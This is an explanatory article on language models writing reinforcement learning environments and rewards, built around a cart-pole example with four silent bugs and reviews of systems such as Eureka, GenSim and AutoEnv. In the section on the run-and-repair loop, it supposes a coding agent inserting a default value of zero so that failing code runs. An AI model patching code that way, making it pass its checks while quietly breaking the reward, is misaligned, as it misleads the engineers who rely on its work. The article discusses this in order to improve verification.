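# Language models as authors of reinforcement learning environments, and how to verify the code they write

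## What is in an environment, and which mistakes raise no error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Roboticists use it to train controllers, mostly in simulation, because a simulated robot costs little and its falls cause no damage. The simulated world and the task within it form the environment, a program that holds a state, receives actions, and returns observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals.

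People have long written environments by hand, but coding models, which are language models that write and edit software, now do part of this work. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *mjlab*, a description of their robot-learning library, that AI agents implemented several recent additions to it from start to finish. Environment code, whoever writes it, can run without an error message and still contain the wrong physics or reward the wrong behaviour. The controller then learns the mistake, and may score very well while doing so. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the environment "the most important file" in a project of this kind, which seems right because everything the controller experiences comes from that file.

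### States, rewards and values

An environment runs in steps. At each step it is in some state, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's moving parts. The policy, which is the rule learned in training, receives an observation and chooses an action. The observation may be the entire state or only the part that sensors would pick up. The environment then computes the next state and returns a number called the reward. A run from a starting state to an end is called an episode.

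Training aims at the sum of rewards over an episode rather than at the next one. This sum is the return, which Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, write as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. The choice changes behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 from "higher" and "lower" replies, and smaller discount factors pushed it towards the 5.6 or so guesses that only a binary search achieves.

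The value of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward. If a pole stays balanced for ever, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of each state is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Many learning algorithms improve their value estimates by bootstrapping, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

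### What reset and step return

The usual software pattern for an environment comes from Gymnasium, the open-source successor to OpenAI's Gym, maintained by the Farama Foundation. An environment has two main functions: `reset` puts it in a starting state, and `step` carries out one action. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) relates these functions to the mathematical definition of an environment, the partially observable Markov decision process. That definition has seven parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$ for the next state, a reward function $R$, a set of possible observations, an observation function $O$, and a distribution $\mu$ of starting states. `reset` draws a state from $\mu$ and returns an observation of it. `step` takes an action $a$ in state $s$, draws the next state $s'$ from $T(s,a)$, and returns an observation from $O(s')$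 and the reward $R(s,a,s')$.

This list leaves out the rule that ends an episode. In theory the process can run forever, but in practice it has to stop, so Towers and colleagues add a function for ending it, "for practical reasons". Gymnasium distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination depends on the state, such as when the robot has reached the goal or fallen over, and means there is no more reward to collect. Truncation comes from an outside limit, usually time, that cuts off an episode that could have continued. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the last lap ends in termination, a driver loses nothing by crossing the line about to crash, but if it ends in truncation, the driver should race as though more laps were coming.

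According to Farama Foundation's interface reference, *Env*, `step` returns five values in order: an observation, a reward, a `terminated` flag, a `truncated` flag, and a dictionary of diagnostic information. The general definitions of the two flags don't settle every case. The same reference gives an agent leaving its physical bounds as a possible truncation, while the cart-pole task below counts a cart leaving its track as terminated. Reaching a time limit can also count as either. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tasks with a real deadline, where the limit is part of the environment and the policy needs to observe the time remaining, from tasks where the limit only serves training.

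Gym used to return one flag, `done`, both when an episode terminated and when it was truncated, for example by a time limit. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains the split into two flags. It reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common learning algorithm) handled time limits correctly. It rejects designs that would have kept old code working, because that code would have run without errors and without using the new information, and prefers a break that people would notice. The split has since become the convention, and the library *Jaxnasium* (October 2026) still follows it.

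The time limit is often set in a wrapper, which is code placed around an environment to change its observations, actions, rewards or time limit. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* shows the layers of the standard task. The outermost is a `TimeLimit` wrapper, followed by two layers that check for correct use, and then the cart-pole program itself. That program has no step limit, so anyone who writes a self-contained version has to add one and choose which flag it sets.

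### Model files and small terms

An author can write the equations of motion by hand, as in the running example. Robotics libraries mostly use a physics engine such as MuJoCo instead, and the author supplies a model file that describes the bodies, the joints between them and the motors. The model file in *Cartpole*, a tutorial for Zakka and colleagues' library mjlab, describes a cart of mass 1 that slides 1.8 m either way along a rail, a pole on a hinge, and a motor with a gear ratio of 10 and a control range from −1 to 1, which gives a maximum force of 10 N. The engine computes the motion from these entries. The author therefore has less algebra to get wrong, but a wrong entry, like a wrong formula, raises no error. For example, MuJoCo takes the dimensions of a box as half-lengths, so an author who enters full lengths gets a box twice as long, wide and high as intended, with no warning.

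The task itself goes into many small functions. In the design that mjlab takes over from Isaac Lab, another robot-learning library, an author writes separate terms for rewards, observations and terminations and registers each with a manager, which calls it at the right moment and combines the results. Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based RL Environment* builds the reward for a cart-pole from five terms: 1 for each step that the episode continues, −2 for a termination, minus the squared pole angle, and small penalties on the speed of the cart (weight 0.01) and of the pole (0.005). The last two are reward shaping, extra reward for intermediate progress that makes learning easier. mjlab's tutorial multiplies instead of adding:

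$$r = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2} \times \frac{1 + g(x)}{2} \times \frac{4 + q(u)}{5} \times \frac{1 + g(\dot\theta)}{2}.$$

The factors reward an upright pole, a centred cart, a small control signal and a slow pole. Each lies between 0 and 1, so a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another.

Small terms are easier to read and test than one long `step` function, but they allow new mistakes that raise no error. Zakka and colleagues point out that misspelling a field name in Isaac Lab's configuration classes creates a new field and leaves the old value in force, "with no error at any stage". The order of operations also matters. In mjlab, each step applies the action, runs the physics, checks for termination, computes the reward, resets the finished environments, and then computes observations. After an automatic reset, the observation therefore belongs to the next episode. *Jaxnasium*,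 which also resets automatically, keeps the old episode's last observation in the information dictionary so that a learning algorithm can still estimate that observation's value after a truncation.

All these pages call their task cart-pole or cartpole, and the tasks differ in nearly everything else:

| | Farama Foundation | Isaac Lab | mjlab (swing-up) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole at the start | within 0.05 rad of upright | within 45° of upright | hanging down |
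| Reward | 1 per step | weighted sum of five terms | product of four factors |
| Termination | pole beyond 12° or cart beyond 2.4 m | cart beyond 3 m | none |
| Truncation | 500 steps (10 s) | 5 s | 50 s |

A fallen pole deliberately doesn't end the episode in Isaac Lab's version, because the penalty on the pole's angle already discourages falling. In the standard version, the same behaviour would be a serious fault. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether the behaviour is intended, so checking needs a specification that states what the environment should do, including its physics, observations, actions, reward and episode rules (how an episode starts and when it ends).

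### The running example

The standard cart-pole task runs through everything that follows. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the policy has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. The specification:

- State and observation: cart position $x$ (m), cart velocity, pole angle $\theta$ from upright (rad), pole angular velocity.
- Actions: 0 pushes the cart left with 10 N, 1 pushes it right with 10 N.
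- Physics: gravity 9.8 m/s², cart mass 1.0 kg, pole mass 0.1 kg, pole half-length 0.5 m, time step 0.02 s, explicit Euler integration (each step uses the old velocities to update positions).
- Start: all four numbers uniformly random between −0.05 and 0.05.
- Reward: 1 for every step, including the last.
- Termination: the pole is more than 12 degrees from upright, or the cart more than 2.4 m from the centre.
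- Truncation: after 500 steps.

The Farama Foundation's documentation page for CartPole covers the actions, observations, reward and episode rules. It omits gravity, the masses, the pole length and the time step, which are in the source code, so anyone who rebuilds the task from the page has to look up or guess these values. Trusted copies are easy to find. For example, rl_traits' *CartPole-v1* reimplements the task in Rust.

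A short version in Python follows, with comments at the four places where the errors go:

```python
G, M_CART, M_POLE = 9.8, 1.0, 0.1
HALF = 0.5                      # error B: 1.0
MAX_ANGLE = 12 * pi / 180       # error C: 12
M = M_CART + M_POLE

def step(self, action):
    x, v, th, w = self.state
    f = 10.0 if action == 1 else -10.0
    tmp = (f + M_POLE * HALF * w**2 * sin(th)) / M
    th_acc = ((G * sin(th) - cos(th) * tmp)     # error A: -G
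              / (HALF * (4/3 - M_POLE * cos(th)**2 / M)))
    x_acc = tmp - M_POLE * HALF * th_acc * cos(th) / M
    x, th = x + 0.02 * v, th + 0.02 * w
    v, w = v + 0.02 * x_acc, w + 0.02 * th_acc
    self.state = (x, v, th, w)
    self.t += 1
    terminated = abs(x) > 2.4 or abs(th) > MAX_ANGLE
    truncated = self.t >= 500   # error D: sets terminated
    return self.state, 1.0, terminated, truncated, {}
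```

One approximation helps in reading the physics. Near upright, and with no push, the pole obeys $\ddot\theta \approx k\,\theta$, with

$$k = \frac{g}{l\,(4/3 - m/M)},$$

where $l$ is the half-length, $m$ the mass of the pole and $M$ the mass of cart and pole together. The values above give $k \approx 15.8$ per second squared. Because $k$ is positive, a tilt accelerates itself: a pole at rest 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from upright would pass the 12-degree limit after about 28 steps, a little over half a second.

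### Four silent errors

A silent error is code that departs from the specification without producing an error message. Each of the four errors below changes one line or constant of the sketch, but the program still starts, accepts actions and returns five outputs of the right types.

Error A gives the gravity term the wrong sign. $k$ is now −15.8, so upright is a stable position and the task is mostly to avoid disturbing the pole. A tilted pole swings back like a pendulum, with a period of about 1.6 seconds. Explicit Euler integration adds a little energy at each step, so the swing grows, but only about fivefold over a full episode. On the same linear approximation, a policy that ignores its observations and alternates left and right pushes would last more than 300 steps, compared with a few dozen in the correct program.

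Error B uses the full pole length, 1.0 m, where the half-length belongs. This mistake is easy to make because the variable is often named just `length`. The constant $k$ drops to 7.9, the unpushed pole takes about 39 steps to pass the limit instead of 28, and each push gives the pole half the angular acceleration. An animation looks normal. The program correctly simulates a pole two metres long, so a test that checks only physical laws is unlikely to catch the error.

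Error C compares an angle in radians with the number 12. Twelve radians is 688 degrees, nearly two full turns, so a pole that topples and hangs below the cart doesn't end the episode. The reward line is still correct as written, but it gives 1 per step, which rewards balancing only if a fall ends the episode. A policy can now collect all 500 points with the pole hanging down, provided it keeps the cart on the track. That exceeds the 475 that the Farama Foundation registers as the task's reward threshold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists units among the things that a good environment contract should specify, which would address this kind of mistake.

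Error D reports the time limit as termination. For any given series of actions, the states, rewards and episode length are unchanged, and only the pair of flags on step 500 differs. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a learning algorithm should bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination, so under error D it assigns zero future value to a pole that is still well balanced at step 500. The five-output interface was meant to prevent this confusion by providing a separate flag for each case, but it can't check that the author has set the right one.

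Mistakes of this sort long predate coding models. Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, found errors in commonly used equations of motion for this task and derived corrected ones. The version history in Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, a MuJoCo version of cart-pole, records a reward bug that lasted through several versions maintained by people. Until version 5, the environment gave its reward for staying upright on every step, even when the pole had already fallen past the limit.

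### Three questions about a generated environment

Whether the code runs is the easiest thing to check. The Python interpreter stops at a missing name, a type checker flags a string in place of a number, and some libraries check the simulation's values as it runs. Zakka and colleagues describe a check in mjlab for infinite and not-a-number (NaN) values, which saves the recent states so that a user can replay the failure. None of these checks catches errors A to D. The values stay finite, and all are plausible except the pole angle under error C. That angle leaves the declared observation range of ±24 degrees, but the sketch never checks it against the range.

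Whether the code matches its specification is a separate question, and with any of the four errors it does not. The answer depends on the specification as much as on the code. In Inverted Pendulum, giving a reward on the step where the pole falls was a bug, but the cart-pole page explicitly specifies a reward on the terminating step. A checker that knew only how balancing tasks generally work, without the specification, could easily replace one environment's rule with the other's by mistake.

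A specification can also fail to describe the task that people wanted. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) give the usual recipe for robot learning as four steps: build a simulation that matches the real world, encode the desired behaviour in a reward function, train, and deploy. They doubt that the second step can easily be automated, because what a robot ought to do is a matter of human preference, and they add that policies which obtain the reward often behave in ways that are "irregular in unexpected ways". Cart-pole has a mild form of this problem. A policy that holds the pole up but lets the cart creep along the track earns the full 500, even if the cart would run off the end at step 510. If the engineer wanted a cart that stays put, the mistake is in the specification rather than the code. Isaac Lab's penalty on cart speed and mjlab's factor for a centred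 cart both come closer to rewarding that behaviour. Comparing the code with the specification, or with another program that follows it, would not reveal the problem, because the creeping cart scores 500 under all of them.

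## How do language models write environments and rewards?

A coding model can write one reward function for a simulator that people built, or it can write everything, including the rules, the levels and the tests. As its share of the code grows, there is less code written by others that could expose its mistakes. Most of the systems below date from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Their rules for accepting or rejecting code still matter, because they determine which mistakes get through, whichever model writes the code.

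### Reward functions for an existing simulator

The narrowest job is to write only the reward function, for a simulator and a task that already exist. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, treat this as a search. Given a simulator $M$ and a description of the task, the aim is to find reward code $R$ that maximises

$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces by training on $R$ in $M$, and $F$, the fitness function, scores that policy on the task. People wrote $F$. In many of the tasks it only records whether the robot succeeded, which is a fair measure but hard to learn from, because an untrained robot almost never succeeds. The search goes as follows:

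1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, without any existing reward. These go into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the task description and some advice on format.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each candidate that runs trains a policy, and $F$ scores the policy.
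4. The best candidate goes back into the prompt with a summary of how $F$ and each component of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

A run has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 candidates for each.

The feedback in step 4 can show, for example, that a penalty stayed near zero throughout training and so had no effect. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only $F$, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. With the full feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat the task designers' own rewards on 24 of 29 tasks. (The abstract says Eureka outperforms human experts on 83 per cent of tasks. That is the same 24 of 29, so the figure seems to include ties.) The final comparison trained five new policies on each reward, so one lucky training run during the search can't explain the result.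 People had tuned the training settings for the human rewards.

$F$ can reveal a mistake in a reward even when the code raises no error and nobody reads it. In cart-pole, for example, suppose $F$ is the number of steps before the episode terminates. A reward with the wrong sign on the pole's angle trains a policy that tips the pole over, so $F$ is low and the search drops the candidate.

But $F$ scores the policy rather than the reward code. If a candidate rewards a fast cart where it should penalise one, the policy might move quickly back and forth along the track with the pole upright for all 500 steps and still get a perfect $F$. $F$ also depends on the simulator the policy trained in. If gravity has the wrong sign (error A), most candidates would score well. If the code compares radians with degrees (error C), a policy could reach 500 with the pole hanging down. An engineer might become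 suspicious if all 16 first attempts succeeded, but the search would pick one of them.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may also be a poor measure of what people want. When training a simulated humanoid to run, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and the one from the original search. A large majority preferred the policy based on the comments, although it ran a little slower.

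*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used human feedback from the start and had no fitness function to choose between candidates. It describes the environment to GPT-4 as a short set of Python classes with types and comments. The prompt also lists useful functions and, in one variant, includes the most similar solved example from a library. The system runs the reward code and returns any error message to the model. This error feedback cut the share of faulty code from 10 per cent to nearly zero. A policy is then trained on the reward, a person comments on a video of the policy, and GPT-4 revises the code.

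Before anyone commented, policies trained on these rewards did about as well as policies trained on expert rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The comments helped where the instruction was vague. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the trained robot lay down with its torso the wrong way up, and one comment about the torso corrected this. The commenter saw only the video and the learning curve, which suggests that people who can't program could do the job, although the researchers wrote the comments in these experiments. A video would immediately show the hanging pole (error C), but a pole twice the right length (error B) would look normal, and the wrong flag at step 500 (error D) wouldn't appear at all.

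Researchers have continued to work on generated rewards, for example in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other groups soon had the model write more than rewards.

### Tasks and their success checks

A robot task also needs objects, starting positions, an instruction in words, and a success check, which is code that reads the simulator state and determines whether the robot completed the task. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) began with ten hand-written tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. GPT-4 proposes a new task by giving a name, a one-sentence description and a list of objects from a fixed stock. It then picks similar tasks from the task library as references and writes the new task as a Python class that places the objects and lists their target positions.

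The code must then be valid Python, and it must run, which removes tasks that call for objects outside the stock. Next, a scripted controller must complete the task in simulation and collect the full reward. Finally, GPT-4 independently judges three times whether the task is interesting and whether the code matches the description. The task enters the library only if the answers agree. GenSim produced 120 tasks that a scripted controller could complete.

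Completing a task doesn't show that the code matches the instructions. The controller moves the objects to the target positions listed in the code, and the success check tests whether they are in those same positions, so the robot can pass while doing the wrong task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the instructions are to put each cylinder on the stand of its own colour, but the code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on one block. They say that their metrics miss this kind of mismatch.

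A task that they print in full appears to have the same fault. The instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, "with the sequence red, blue, green, and yellow from bottom to top". The code defines six positions per zone, enough for a pyramid, but uses only the first four, so the red, blue and green blocks end up side by side, with the yellow one resting on the red and the blue.

GPT-4's vote catches some of these mismatches. One proposed task was to move L-shaped blocks into new slots so that their colours ran in a set order from left to right. In one answer, GPT-4 pointed out that the code ignored this order. In another answer to the same question, it rejected the task only because it was too similar to an existing one.

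Wang and colleagues also had three people judge 30 generated tasks, mostly by watching videos to see whether the robot's actions matched the instructions. The judges averaged between 5 and 17 seconds per task, and passed 80, 63 and 41 per cent of the tasks. They disagreed so much that it is hard to say what share of the tasks was correct.

Flawed tasks can still be useful for training. A policy trained first in simulation on 70 tasks written by GPT-4, and then on a small amount of real data, succeeded in 62.5 per cent of trials on a real arm. A policy that started with only hand-written tasks succeeded in 39.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not say how much better the first policy would have been if every instruction had matched its code.

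In *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023; a different Wang), the model also sets up the training. The system starts with a robot and a randomly chosen object, such as a microwave with a list of its joints. For the microwave, GPT-4 might propose heating a bowl of soup and name the door and timer knob as the relevant parts. The system fetches models of the bowl and other suitable objects from a database, and GPT-4 sets their sizes and positions and decides whether doors start open or closed. GPT-4 then splits the task into sub-tasks and chooses a method for each: motion planning, trajectory optimisation (which adjusts a whole movement at once) or reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it also writes the reward function.

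RoboGen runs the learning algorithm eight times per sub-task and starts the next sub-task from the end state with the highest reward. It therefore uses the reward GPT-4 wrote for both training and selection, whereas Eureka selects with a human-written $F$. Suppose the reward for opening the microwave depends mostly on how close the gripper is to the door. A run that ends with the gripper against a closed door could then have the highest reward, and the next sub-task, putting the bowl inside, would start with the door shut.

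Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenSim2*, measured how often such tasks get solved. Their system extends GenSim to objects with moving parts, such as boxes with lids. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images receives a picture of the scene with marked key points, and writes constraints for a motion planner instead of a reward. Hua and colleagues report an execution rate, the share of attempts in which the whole pipeline ran without an error, and a solution rate, the share in which the system solved the generated task. They also ran RoboGen for comparison:

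| Tasks and system | Ran without error | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single motion, GenSim2 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Single motion, RoboGen | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Several steps, GenSim2, built from existing tasks | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Several steps, GenSim2, planned by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Several steps, GenSim2, planned by OpenAI's o1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Several steps, RoboGen | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The RoboGen figures come from Hua and colleagues, who built the rival system GenSim2. They used sub-tasks of RoboGen's longer tasks as its single-motion tasks, so the two systems were not solving the same problems. The gap between the execution and success rates in each row is more informative. Both systems had an execution rate of 0.94, but 16 in 100 GenSim2 attempts ran without solving the task, compared with 36 in 100 for RoboGen. Hua and colleagues think RoboGen does worse because training on a generated reward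 is more fragile than planning a motion.

An unsolved task may be impossible, or it may be a sensible task with a bad reward or plan, and the rates don't distinguish between these. A solved task may also be the wrong one, as with GenSim's cylinders. A mistake that makes a task easier also improves its chance of passing a filter that keeps only solved tasks. In cart-pole, errors A and C both make it easier to collect 500 points, so such a filter would keep both faulty versions and, if the learning algorithm was weak, might reject the correct one.

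Both GenSim and RoboGen appear in the references of later work on generated simulations, such as *ReGen* (2025).

### Terrain

*Eurekaverse* (2024) uses a language model to write the training environment rather than a goal or reward. The model writes programs for the courses on which a four-legged robot learns parkour, and the courses change as the policy improves so that the robot keeps meeting challenges it can learn from. The resulting policy did better than earlier policies trained on human-designed courses, both in simulation and on a real robot. The system needs a fair number of samples from the model to find useful courses, and it gives the model feedback only as text, without pictures of the terrain.

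Mistakes in terrain code are probably less harmful than mistakes in a reward. A gap might be too wide to jump, or a wall might leave room to walk around it, and either mistake would waste training time or teach a bad habit. The real-world trial is also an independent test, because the generated code doesn't affect how real obstacles behave.

### Whole environments from a description

*DeLF* (Afshar and Li, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write complete Gym-style environments in two stages. First, GPT-4 is given a description of the task and proposes what the policy should observe and which actions it should have, explaining why these are enough to learn from. The user corrects any obvious mistakes. GPT-4 then fills in a program template that has empty functions for the transition, the reward and the termination rule. The user runs the code and passes any errors back to GPT-4.

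Afshar and Li tried this on four tasks and counted the rounds of correction needed before the code ran. A grid world with a key and a lock took two rounds, a product recommender three, a self-driving car six, and a swimming robot fewer than ten. For the swimmer, they avoided the standard name so that GPT-4 would be less likely to copy the MuJoCo version from memory.

The recommender environment whose code Afshar and Li print is a success when measured by rounds until execution, but a policy can't learn anything from it. The policy is supposed to learn which products a user likes. In the code, the user's response is randomly chosen as 0 or 1, regardless of the product, and that number is the reward, so every policy earns about 0.5 per step. A comment beside the random choice says that it simulates user feedback, so GPT-4 may have intended a placeholder. Afshar and Li praise GPT-4 for including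 the user's purchase history among the observations at the first attempt, but the code never updates the history, so it stays at zero.

The template also makes error D (reporting the time limit as termination) easy to make, because its `step` function always returns `False` for truncation. This is correct if a wrapper sets the time limit, as in the standard cart-pole, but GPT-4 put the recommender's limit of about 100 steps inside the environment, where termination was the only flag available. The printed code goes back to the older interface, which has one flag for both kinds of ending.

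*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automated the corrections as well. Its environments are small text worlds, such as mazes, puzzles and farms, in which language models are the players. They have no robots and little physics, but the path from an idea to working code is similar, and the paper documents it in detail.

The process begins with a theme, such as a dream of strange rooms joined by coloured doors. A language model expands the theme into a description with goals, rules, state variables and conditions for reward, then turns the description into a YAML file, a plain-text list of named fields. The file for a Connect Four game gives the size of the board, the opponent's strategy, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a timeout, and a limit of 40 steps. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, then write the code in three layers. One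 holds the rules, one selects what the player observes, and one puts the observation into words or pictures. The agents also write a generator for new levels and a validator that checks each level and estimates its highest possible reward.

A basic test then imports the code, resets the environment, takes a step, and calls the generator and the validator. If anything fails, the agents read the error messages and edit the code, for up to 40 rounds. Code that still fails is out. Three further checks follow:

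- Execution: a simple language-model player tries the environment for a short while, and a crash or a hang rules it out.
- Valid levels: the generator makes up to 15 levels, and the validator checks, for example, whether the player can reach the goal. At least one level must pass.
- Reliability: a weaker model (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-V3.1) both play. If the weaker one consistently earns more, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward is close to random and discard the environment.

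Of 100 themes, 90 passed the first check, 87 the second and 65 the third. The pass rates among environments that reached each check were 90.0, 96.7 and 74.7 per cent. Each environment cost about $4.12 to generate.

For 25 of the themes, a person reviewed the text before coding began and told the model what to make explicit. Of these, 80 per cent passed all the checks, compared with 60 per cent of the other 75. Chance could explain part of the difference because the numbers are small, but Zhang and colleagues' example makes the effect plausible. The original dream theme mentioned "weird physics like anti gravity or time distortion". After the review, the theme specified that the red and blue doors swap destinations in an anti-gravity room, and that a player in a slow-time room must wait one turn before using a door. These rules are specific enough for a person or a model to implement and for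 someone else to check.

Of the three checks, only the reliability check bears on whether the reward makes sense, and it accounted for 22 of the 35 rejections. It would have a fair chance of catching a reward like the recommender's coin toss, but it can't catch a wrong rule that still rewards skill. If the code swaps two doors by mistake, both players face the same swapped doors, and the stronger one should still get out first. The check would also miss the four cart-pole errors, because none of them would give a worse player an advantage.

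In 8 of the 36 environments that Zhang and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the rules deliberately contradict what words usually mean. For example, poison restores health. Someone who read only the code would report a bug, and would need the description or the YAML file to learn that the rule was intended.

### The loop that runs and repairs code

In most of the systems from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 answered a fixed series of prompts, and a script or a person ran the result. By 2026, coding agents were running and fixing the code themselves. Zakka and colleagues, for example, report that AI agents extended mjlab from start to finish. *RoboSimStudio* (2026), a toolkit for turning real robot scenes into simulated tasks, is intended for both agents and humans. In some other projects, agents translate an existing environment into faster code, which leaves the original as a reference. In others,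 such as Gym-Anything for Robotics, additional models audit the agents' work.

The loop is much the same everywhere. The agent runs the code, reads the error message, edits the code and runs it again, until the code runs without an error message or the agent runs out of rounds. Code whose only errors are silent passes on the first round, and the agent has no reason to look at it again. Any of the four cart-pole errors would pass AutoEnv's basic test this way, whether the agent had 40 rounds or 400. A better model may make fewer silent errors, but the loop gives it no information about those that remain.

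Repairs can introduce silent errors too. Suppose a reward function uses the height of the pole's tip, but the simulator has no such variable, so Python stops with an error. The agent could compute the height from the angle or insert a default value of zero. Either edit lets the code run without an error message, but with the second, the reward no longer depends on the height.

The loop can correct whatever its tests measure. Eureka's search removes many silent mistakes in rewards because it gives the language model feedback on how the trained policy behaved. An engineer can also turn a requirement into a test that reports an error when the program violates it. For instance, a test could start the pole at rest, 0.05 radians from upright, apply each of the two pushes separately, and average the resulting angular accelerations. The average should point away from upright. Error A makes it point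 back towards upright, so the test fails and gives the agent an error message to work from.

However, somebody has to think of that test, and it helps if the test comes from a different source than the code. In AutoEnv, the same agents write the environment and its validator from the same YAML file. If that file gave cart-pole's angle limit as 12 without a unit, the agents could read it as radians in both programs, and the validator would pass the faulty environment.

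## How do wrong rewards and episode rules mislead training?

A learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high return under the code as written, even where the code departs from the specification. An error in the reward or the episode rules can therefore change which behaviour earns the highest return. For simple errors, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to predict that behaviour before training.

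### A bonus on every step

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote for a grid world where the policy had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward included 0.02 for every move forward. The trained policy walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes.

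Discounting explains why so small a bonus can do this. A bonus $b$ on every step, for ever, is worth $b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\gamma)$, or $100b$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that collects the bonus for $n$ steps and then finishes gets

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n,$$

and a policy that never finishes gets more than this by

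$$\gamma^n\left(\frac{b}{1-\gamma} - 1\right).$$

The difference is positive whenever $b$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, here 0.01, no matter how near the goal is. In the circling example, turns earn nothing, but a loop with two forward moves for each turn still averages 0.013 per step, for a discounted total of about 1.3. A time limit helps only a little. With 100 steps left and no reward afterwards, loitering still beats finishing at once if $b$ is above 0.016.

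A penalty on every step has the opposite effect. At 0.02 per step, wandering forever gives a return of −2. If stepping into lava ends the episode without further penalty, a policy that hasn't yet found the goal does best by stepping into the lava immediately.

Sometimes the specification requires a reward on every step. The standard cart-pole task has one, and Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics package describe a maze setting in which the goal stays in place and reward accumulates for as long as the robot remains near it. Adding up the rewards shows which behavior a policy will prefer, but whether that preference is a fault depends on the specification.

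### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The author of the reward chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says how promising it is, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps the discounted extras sum to

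$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode terminates, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends on the start and not on anything the policy does, so all policies keep their ranking.

Suppose the potential is 0.5 while the policy holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.5, which is discounted to −0.495, so the two rewards cancel. If the code instead gave 0.5 for each pickup, a policy could pick up and drop the key every two steps for a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.99^2) \approx 25$, about 25 times the reward for reaching the goal.

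On the step that reaches the goal with the key in hand, the potential falls from 0.5 to zero, so the shaping term is −0.5. This looks like a bug that penalizes success, so a code reviewer or a coding model might well remove the term, which would also remove the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues point out that the rewards in their study don't have this form and so lack this guarantee. The better ones give each bonus only once and record which bonuses the policy has already received. This stops the policy from collecting a bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route it prefers. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away, and fetching an unnecessary key makes the trip 40 steps. The direct route is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. With a one-time bonus of 0.5 for reaching the key at step 20, the detour is worth about 0.67 for the goal plus 0.41 for the key, or 1.08.

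### Endings that are wrong or missing

Error D (reporting the time limit as termination) makes the learning target wrong but leaves the rewards unchanged. For a well-balanced pole at step 500, the correct target is the reward of 1 plus the discounted value of the next state, or 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The wrong flag removes the next state's value, so the target is only 1.

The policy observes the cart and the pole but not the time, so the same state has a target near 100 at step 250 and 1 at step 500, and the value estimate settles somewhere between them. If all balanced states are treated as one state and one step in 500 is wrongly flagged as terminal, the value $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.998\,V$, which gives about 83 instead of 100. With a limit of 100 steps, it would be about 50. In cart-pole, the policy may still learn to balance, because the error lowers the value of all upright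 states by a similar amount and states with a falling pole are still worth far less.

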